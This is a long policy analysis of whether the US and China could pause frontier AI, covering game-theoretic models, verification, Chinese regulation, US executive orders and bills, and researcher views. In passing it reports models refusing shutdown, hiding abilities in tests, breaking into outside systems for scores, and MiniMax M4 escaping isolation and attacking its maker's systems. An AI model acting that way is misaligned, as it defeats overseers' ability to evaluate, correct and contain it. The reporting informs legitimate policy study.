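Researchers who study the AI race disagree about which version is closer to reality. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue for the first, which they call a trust dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it would also increase the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI. A state that puts survival first should therefore prefer mutual restraint. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study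 from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that which version applies depends on how the perceived risks compare with the gain from being first. If the risks seem larger, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

### How danger changes the calculation

Beliefs about danger and about rivals therefore interact. Return to the version in which continuing alone is worth 5, and suppose that an AI catastrophe would hurt both countries equally. Suppose also that one country racing is as dangerous as two. The danger then takes the same number of points, *d*, off every outcome except the one in which both pause. Pausing is better if

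*p* > 2 / (1 + *d*).

If *d* is 1 or less, pausing is never better. If *d* is 2, pausing is better only if the rival's chance of pausing exceeds two thirds, as in the first example. If *d* is 9, a chance above one fifth is enough. Researchers who see little danger would reject a pause whatever they think of the rival, while those who see great danger might accept one even if the rival will probably continue. For researchers between these extremes, the answer depends on how much they trust the rival to pause.

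Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result with a more detailed model. They assume that a country racing to superintelligence runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the loss from a catastrophe would be small compared with the prize, both countries race, especially when they are nearly level. If the loss would be very large, both pause. For some losses in between, each country would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In another case, the leader pauses but the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

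Their 15% is a judgment based on surveys with widely varying answers, so the model can't show which case applies to the real world. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The model does explain how someone could oppose a pause today and support one later, after an accident made the danger look worse.

How much a leader would lose by pausing alone is also uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader six months ahead of a follower that initially gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. These figures describe a scenario and aren't estimates of the real gap between the United States and China. If they are roughly right, though, a leader could pause alone for a few months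 without losing its lead, and the score of 0 for doing so would be too low.

### What a question about a pause should specify

The example gives different answers to four questions that a careless pollster might treat as the same.

| Question | If continuing alone is worth 3 | If continuing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Should both countries pause? | Yes | Yes |
| Should your country pause alone? | No | No |
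| If the rival has already paused, should your country join? | Yes | No |
| Should your country pause? | Only if the rival is likely enough to pause | No |

The last question, which doesn't mention the rival, is the hardest to interpret. A "no" might mean that the researcher sees little danger, distrusts the rival or wants to win. The question about joining separates distrust from a wish to win, so it would be worth adding to any survey that asks about pausing alone and pausing together.

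Public statements suggest that such conditions matter. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

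In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, about 30 forum users voted for the policies they supported. A global pause starting immediately had the strongest support, while a unilateral pause had almost none. The voters chose to take part and weren't a sample of AI researchers, so only the contrast between the two options is of interest.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a way to measure conditional support directly. Employees of frontier companies would say whether they would stop advancing AI for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab in the world signed the same pledge. If each person could choose N and K, the answers would show how many others would have to join them. A pledge to stop work would also reveal more than a survey answer, although people might refuse to sign for fear of losing their jobs.

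### Whether a slowdown could be verified

Inspections could give a country better grounds for believing that its rival had paused. They could also leave each country with less to gain from cheating, because its rival would find out and respond. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance. Researchers disagree about how close states are to being able to do this.

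The most optimistic recent argument comes from Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety. In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they say that the United States and China don't need new technology for a slowdown. Under their plan, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies. They could visit offices and data centres, question staff, and read company messages, code and records of computer use. To find hidden projects, investigators would compare chip makers' sales records with the chips that companies had declared, and check satellite images and electricity use.

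Their precedent is the nuclear inspections in which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Inspectors can similarly count the large numbers of chips needed to train a frontier model. Research ideas are harder to track because people can carry them in their heads, so the comparison works better for limits on big training runs than for a ban on AI research in general.

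Other researchers think verification needs more work. Singer called the science of verification "nascent". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that existing AI chips may not be secure against well-resourced states, and that AI is improving faster than evaluators' ability to test it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western authors, compares methods based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. It concludes that the methods vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries would accept will take more research and testing.

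The two sides disagree less about technology than they seem to. Choussat and Khoja accept that monitoring devices that protect company secrets aren't yet robust against a hostile state. They propose giving up most of the secrecy, arguing that states can already steal trade secrets from AI companies, so inspectors would learn little that spies couldn't.

That is the weakest part of their case, because an inspector with access to a company's code and messages could get nearly all of its secrets, while a spy may get only some. In Gan's model, the follower catches up faster when it gets more of the leader's knowledge, so intrusive inspection could shrink the lead that makes a pause tolerable to the leader. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not this loss of security.

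Agreements may also become harder to police over time. Gan assumes that countries keep adding computing power during a pause, so a country that secretly resumed training would catch up sooner. In the main example, the time available to respond falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. Cooperation stops being worthwhile for both countries after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Limiting new chips might make the response time shrink more slowly, but inspectors would have to police chip production too.

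An agreement must also offer China something. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They also say the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In the two-country example, a penalty that reduced the value of continuing alone from 5 to 3 would make a pause possible. But the threat could also confirm China's suspicion that the United States wants to contain it, which would reduce each side's trust in the other.

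Even with perfect inspection, countries could disagree about when a pause should end. Dean Ball, whose objections appear in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), asked what would happen if one country thought the conditions had been met and the other didn't. He also asked whether the United States would have to stop its investors from funding laboratories in third countries and revoke researchers' passports to keep them from moving there. Even a researcher who trusted China completely could reject a pause for these reasons.

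## Researchers' views and policy in China

An agreement between countries to slow frontier AI would need the support of China's government, which wants AI to stay under human control but hasn't proposed slowing its development. Its position is close to Gao Wen's, and to that of most respondents in the two Chinese surveys, who wanted binding rules but didn't support a pause. Some Chinese researchers want stricter limits than the state has set. Many of them advise officials or work at state-backed institutions, so it is hard to tell who has influenced whom.

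### Rules on releasing models

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to register generative AI models that could sway public opinion, and the models must pass a security assessment before release. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, companies must show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and are reliable enough. A voluntary national standard from 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk to check. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on monitoring and assessing AI risks. They took effect in January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*.

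These rules mainly target forbidden content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. Euronews reported that the reviews don't cover changes companies make to a model after release. The 2023 rules also apply only to services for the public, so a company could use a powerful model to automate its own research without this review.

The courts have started to add duties for developers. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which the provider of a generative AI program is liable for harm only if it was at fault. But under the official commentary, developers and providers must take more care as their systems become more autonomous.

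### Open-weight models and wide use

President Xi Jinping set out the state's broader aims at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source, and praised China's AI Plus programme for spreading AI through the economy. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China saw a strategic motive, since cheap, open Chinese models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

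China has since moved to limit this openness. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that on 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover running restricted models on servers abroad, but not using them over the internet. Six days later, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

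The draft would mainly protect Chinese technology and secrets. For example, it would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not have been trained on such data, so export controls are a poor substitute for safety tests.

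### Official language on loss of control

In the same speech, Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote for DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control over AI specifically, but doubted that it proved concern about AI pursuing its own goals. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A day earlier, the Communist Party's main theory journal had published an essay whose idea of control seemed to include preserving people's own judgment and power.

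Officials have been more specific in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a technical document that a national standards committee, TC260, published in September 2026. It is the latest version of guidance that isn't legally binding. The committee warned that AI was starting to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction might escape their control. It described models that had refused to shut down, hidden their abilities during tests, and broken into real outside systems to get better scores. The same month, Wagner and Lindblad (2026) reported in *AI Safety in China* that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

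Yet the committee called promoting innovation the "first priority" and proposed only to study shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risks. The government therefore recognises many of the dangers that supporters of a halt describe, but does not conclude that development should stop.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another DigiChina contributor, attributed the change in language to the progress of Chinese models. In Lu's account, while those models lagged behind, officials saw dangers from the models themselves as distant and thought it was enough to regulate applications. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, officials have more reason to take the dangers seriously and to reassure foreign customers. Lu added that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

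### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's main international initiative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that 29 countries became founding members on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union didn't join. At least five more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

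Under the agreement, WAICO will promote international cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of these involves inspecting training runs or enforcing a limit on them.

WAICO could eventually become the kind of international institution that Zeng Yi wants. But without the United States, it couldn't supervise a slowdown by the two leading countries. Schaefer noted that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations hadn't been very successful, though this one offers developing countries more.

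### Where some researchers want more

Researchers and the state differ most clearly on superintelligence. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the 2025 call to prohibit its development, and Zeng thinks it would be better to slow down a bit. Xi and the standards committee want to keep AI under control while development continues.

Other researchers want stronger rules without a general slowdown. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, six researchers, four of them at Tsinghua, Fudan and Tongji universities, recommend that China legally require frontier developers to test models for catastrophic risks and to maintain a policy stating in advance which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safety measures. Existing rules require a review before release and reports of incidents, but the researchers consider emergency preparation during development inadequate. They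 compare their proposal to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

The proposal fits easily into Chinese policy. A national emergency plan from February 2025 already lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics, and the law divides emergency management into four phases, beginning with prevention and early warning. Regulators could adopt the new duties and still prioritize development. But the duties could delay some models, because a developer that reached a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards would have to wait.

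The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary version in July 2025. Under it, a developer would add protections if its model approached a "yellow line", and crossing a "red line" could lead to limits on further development or release. Legal scholars have also drafted proposals for a comprehensive AI law. A group at Nanjing University wanted a short law of general principles, with details left to later regulations, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Such a law wouldn't by itself give developers the specific duties that the six researchers want.

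### How researchers reach officials

Chinese academics have several ways to bring such proposals to the government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study based on dozens of interviews, describes academics as a main channel for policy ideas. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired an advisory body for the science ministry. In 2021 that body published ethical norms calling for AI to always remain under human control. Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy and directs an institute in Beijing that appears to test Chinese models for safety.

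Researchers also reach officials through state-backed laboratories. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence both test models for dangerous abilities, as does the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, so their staff can give officials measurements as well as opinions. Research institutes and companies also helped write the September framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released", 2026). But companies and researchers may have wanted different things, and the published text doesn't identify who asked for what.

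### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The best-known organisation linking these researchers is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its founders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. Singer and colleagues trace its origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. The foreign institutes prompted them to want a Chinese one so that China could take part in the international discussions.

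At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. The next month, Communist Party leaders adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, but did not specify which risks it should cover. Several groups then competed to become the national institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a Chinese safety network, but months passed without an official announcement.

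The association finally appeared in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. It linked existing institutions in a network, so the government didn't have to choose one of the rival groups. Members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy, CAICT and an industrial development centre under the industry ministry. Tsinghua is at the centre of the network and provides its address and telephone number.

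MIRI lists Yao, Xue and Zeng among the association's leaders. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, became its chief public advocate and said the government supported it, though her name wasn't on its website. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order.

As of June 2025, the association had no apparent staff or budget of its own and didn't test models in its own name. Its main job was to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues thought the government backed the association mostly to gain a place in global discussions, not out of deep worry about safety.

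The association's clearest practical effect so far has been on voluntary pledges. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, promised an industry alliance that they would assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, the association convened a session at which the alliance updated these pledges to cover misuse of frontier AI, and five more companies signed.

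### The evidence of a link to Xi

Singer and colleagues suggest that the association's members "may be influencing" China's leaders. In April 2025, two months after the association's launch, Xi led a Politburo meeting on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The association's founders had asked in their launch document for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might threaten human existence. Xi also knew of at least one of the association's leaders, Yao, whom he had praised in a public letter in 2024.

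The timing is consistent with the association having influenced officials, but the wording is weak evidence that it did. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response are standard terms in China's emergency law, which also covers floods and epidemics. Officials could have applied them to AI without reading anything the association wrote. The national emergency plan had also listed AI incidents in February 2025, the month the association launched, so work on the plan must have started earlier.

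It is similarly unclear whether researchers influenced Xi's insistence in 2026 that AI should always be under human control. Xue's committee had used almost the same words five years earlier, but Fu had led work on principles for "controllable" AI in 2019, and the word has many uses in Chinese policy. A new rule that copied a detailed proposal, such as a particular threshold for stopping the release of a model, would be better evidence of influence.

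### How the state can shape researchers' views

The state also influences researchers. Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, and research priorities usually follow national goals. The government can choose which laboratories to back and which experts sit on committees, so the researchers with the most access may be those whose opinions already suited it. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus prize essay by a graduate of a Singapore university, argues that closeness to the state gives Chinese researchers influence at home but makes foreign colleagues doubt their independence.

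Researchers' own views can be hard to separate from government policy. Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, signed the 2025 Shanghai statement, and a year later he appeared on state television to praise Xi's speech, as Fudan University reported. Wei may sincerely agree with both, but if he had disagreed with Xi, he would probably not have said so on state television.

Political limits affect public speech more generally. The monthly digital rights report from the group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) describes increasingly sophisticated censorship and Chinese AI models that reflect ideological restrictions. Researchers may avoid a subject without anyone ordering them to, though the report doesn't show that officials have silenced any researcher for wanting a pause.

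Even mild caution could distort the public debate. Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers want development to continue and 40 want it to slow down. If all 60 speak publicly but only 10 of the 40 do, 86% of those who speak (60 of 70) will support continued development. Foreign readers would then see far more agreement with policy than there is.

Researchers and officials may also agree because they reacted to the same events. Both could have become more worried about AI after reading about the Hugging Face break-in, without either persuading the other. Disagreement with policy is more informative, because researchers can't have copied a view from the government that it doesn't hold. Yao and Zeng, for example, want limits on superintelligence that the government hasn't adopted.

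### Zeng's warnings in state media

State media have published some of these disagreements. In a July 2023 Global Times article cited by MIRI, Zeng warned that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. In February 2026 China Daily published his call to slow down.

Both pieces appeared in English, so editors may have wanted to show foreigners that China takes safety seriously. Zeng also favours international institutions, which suits Chinese diplomacy. A speech Yao gave in Shanghai in 2024 is better evidence that scientists can raise the subject at home. He spoke at the opening of a major AI conference that included a high-level meeting on global governance. He said AI was like a new species far more powerful than people, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

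Officials may tolerate general warnings like these because they don't conflict with any particular policy. A stronger test of that tolerance would be whether state media would publish a researcher who wanted China to slow down before other countries do, or who accused a leading Chinese company of recklessness.

State media treat American calls for a slowdown very differently. In the Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, Ma (2026) praised Chinese companies' restraint but accused others of hyping the risks of Chinese models. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the newspaper that constraints must accompany growing capabilities. But he criticised Dario Amodei for treating a shared danger as a contest. Amodei had just said that American companies shouldn't pause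 unless China did too.

### What companies do

Company practice has lagged behind these concerns. Concordia AI found that three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluations, but nobody appears to have updated that count. Z.ai had begun to share more about its risk assessments by December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). No Chinese company was among the index's top three.

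Companies may run tests without publishing the results. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks. But outsiders can't check unpublished tests. Euronews reported that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training.

Legal duties might prompt companies to strengthen their safety policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that five American companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. This supports the six researchers' argument that China should make such policies compulsory.

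Some Chinese companies have become more careful. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Model's capability in a risk area | Condition for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Passes the applicable safety assessment |
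| L2 | Matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight models, but is below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Matches or exceeds frontier models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin, written records and approval by the committee |

This policy goes further than a general promise to test, because DeepSeek says it won't release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. But the tiers depend on what other companies have built. If a rival published a stronger model, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming safer. DeepSeek could answer that its release would then add little danger, since anyone could already download the stronger model. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release would make the next easier to justify.

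The committee's members will come from DeepSeek's own teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. The tiers apply only to releasing models, not to training them.

MiniMax's new M4 model shows why companies might want such limits. Ma said that in tests it broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks, escaped from isolation and attacked the company's own systems. MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version and planned to offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. Such restrictions may not last, because users can remove or weaken an open-weight model's safeguards, as the standards committee warned in September.

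Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have reportedly announced restrictions too. Researchers' warnings may have contributed, but the companies also had to consider new export rules and their own alarming test results.

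## Researchers' views and policy in the United States, Europe and other countries

China's government has imposed some of the binding rules that most respondents to the Chinese surveys wanted. The American federal government prefers voluntary agreements, even though AI experts in the United States told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they wanted more regulation. It has also rejected a slowdown in AI development, while many employees of AI companies want the world to be able to carry one out.

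### The Trump administration

President Donald Trump's main aim for AI is to stay ahead of China. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an order on frontier models because he disliked the draft. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". The version he signed in June lets companies choose whether to show new models to the government before release. It gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

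Three leading Republicans rejected a pause or slowdown in September. Trump called the companies' warnings "a hoax" and said robots wouldn't take over the world, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), and wanted companies to take the lead in making AI safer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Qi reported that he also wanted AI labs held accountable for what they create.

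A Chinese commitment to pause, with inspections, would address the objection Johnson and Bessent raised, but not Trump's, because someone who thinks the danger is invented has no reason to slow down even if every rival does. In the two-country example, Bessent's remark is about the chance that the rival pauses, and Trump's is about the size of the danger.

On 29 September the White House announced an accord with AI companies. Trump has called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. A task force of senior officials, led by the director of national intelligence, held its first official meeting on 15 October and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported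 in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the task force agreed some with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company promised:

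- By 31 December 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will set minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

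The government has sometimes acted more forcefully. In June it used export control law to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, describes a secret system that works like licensing for American frontier models but exempts Chinese open-weight ones. If that description is right, an American company might have to hold back a model while Americans freely downloaded a Chinese rival, even though the policy is meant to keep the United States ahead of China.

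Trump also signed an order on 29 September that replaces the government's official term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Supporters of a ban on "superintelligence" use that word in a much narrower sense. A future survey asking Americans about such a ban would therefore need to define the term, or some respondents might think the question was about chatbots.

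### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

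| Bill | What the government could limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Models it considers dangerous, but without binding federal safety standards | Proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat; the Republican who co-led the July version hasn't formally joined |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
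| SAFE AI Act | The release of unsafe models, the growth of AI capabilities, and the computing power and other inputs used to develop frontier models | Discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. This emergency power is narrow, since the risk must be both imminent and "catastrophic", meaning harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Violating an emergency order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the bill's upper revenue threshold of $5 billion, so the threat of criminal charges would probably matter more. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists this version as pending in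 committee.

The three bills roughly match different positions among researchers. The FRONTIER Act is closest to the view of Gao Wen, who wants to restrict only risky systems. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before release, much like aviation certification, which is Gong Ke's model.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards a slowdown. Under the Act, a federal centre for AI standards could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep people involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before they were used, even internally, which would address Brandon Houghton's worry that companies could keep their most advanced systems for themselves.

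The law's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. In September Amodei feared that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which would be before most of the law took effect.

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress. Democratic control could help all three proposals, but Trump could still veto them.

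Some states have acted without waiting for Congress. The Center for American Progress notes that an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as testing grounds for different approaches, though they disagree with each other and with foreign governments about basic definitions.

### Where policy differs from what researchers asked for

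Federal policy does least to meet the July request from company staff for international work on ways to pace AI. The accord's deadlines cover safety controls inside American companies, and none commits anyone to develop ways to verify a slowdown. The auditors are a step towards Amodei's proposal, but he wanted governments to require evaluators with the kind of ongoing access an employee has.

The administration told the companies that they could slow down by themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told them to "go ahead" and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". That is a fair reply to a company that wants to delay its own model, but not to companies that want to slow down together, because competition law may forbid them to agree on it. Leicht and Singer report that some people think the president could use that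 law to stop such coordination.

Leicht also writes that companies would first have to agree on what "paced" development means, for example a limit on capabilities or on computing power, and then on how to check compliance. They would also need the government to remove legal barriers and to do two things that voluntary promises can't: turn the standard into law, so that no company could back out, and eventually extend it to other countries.

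Policy also differs from researchers' wishes on transparency. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured it, but the government's framework for reviewing new models is secret. The Center for American Progress reports that people have sued to have it published. Under such a system, officials may learn a great deal about a model, but academics have no information with which to judge the quality of the review.

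The July signers wanted the means to slow AI development in future. The government went further in one respect, removing two models from the market within weeks of signing an order that gave it no power to do so. But the ban dealt with a cybersecurity weakness in those models and didn't stop Anthropic from training new ones, so it would have done little for a researcher who wanted frontier AI to slow down.

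### How researchers reach American officials

Researchers have sometimes spoken to Congress directly. In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Amodei testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the same two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. The senators were already interested in AI when they held the hearing, so the witnesses may not have persuaded them. But scientists can evidently find allies in both parties and still wait more than three years for a law.

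Companies have easier access to lawmakers. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on frontier AI, and Sam Altman met congressional leaders that same week. Representatives Trahan and Jay Obernolte were circulating a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, at the same time (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). They introduced the FRONTIER Act in July as part of that broader plan (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). OpenAI was therefore lobbying while the bill took shape, but showing that it influenced the bill would require finding provisions that were added only after OpenAI had proposed them.

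AI companies also have influence because the government needs their models. Singer observes that the companies have become central partners in national security despite the public quarrels. Officials who rely on Anthropic's software have a reason to listen to the company that they don't have with professors.

Independent scientists could also influence policy through advisory posts. The task force has commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic would let the advisers discuss loss of control. But Sacks, their co-chair, is an investor who had already accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", so the advisers may not be sympathetic to researchers who want a slowdown.

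Signed statements have drawn more attention than policy action. More than 1,300 company employees asked for a way to control the pace of AI development, and six weeks later the president dismissed similar concerns from their companies' leaders.

Their employers' interests make these statements harder to interpret. Staff who own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic could profit from rules that kept out new competitors. Sacks added that companies have a selfish reason to be careful, since they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

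However, Trump and Sacks disagree about what the companies would gain. Trump found it suspicious that industry leaders wanted rules that could bankrupt them, while Sacks thought the rules would protect them from rivals. Who is closer to the truth depends on the rule, because expensive audits would favour the leaders but a waiting period would restrict them.

Liability is also a poor reason to dismiss a warning, because a company that expects to pay for a disaster must think one is possible.

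Giving more weight to people who disagree with their employer can reduce the problem. Signing was less likely to please managers at Meta, whose chief executive later rejected a coordinated slowdown, than at Anthropic. Academics have weaker commercial interests, though many have received grants from these companies or worked for them.

### The Trump–Xi talks

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during economic talks a few days before their presidents met in Washington in late September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Reuters reported that the American side had raised the idea of asking AI labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-driven cyberattacks. A Chinese state television account argued that before discussing rules, the United States should prove that they worked on its own companies, including through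 outside audits.

The summit led China and the United States to establish a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and to agree to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither agreement limits the AI that either country may build. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

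The two governments used different names for the technology. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said that the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The difference probably doesn't matter for talks about hacking, but negotiators would need a shared definition before they could restrict superintelligence in the narrower sense.

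On 11 November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue. It is less clear whether the incident channel is working.

Scientists have no stated role in either agreement. The Center for American Progress had proposed a regular working group on pacing AI that would include scientists, companies and safety organisations from both countries. It also wanted the governments to define a "genuine security threat" and encourage publication of research on controlling AI. Of its five proposals, the governments most clearly adopted the incident channel.

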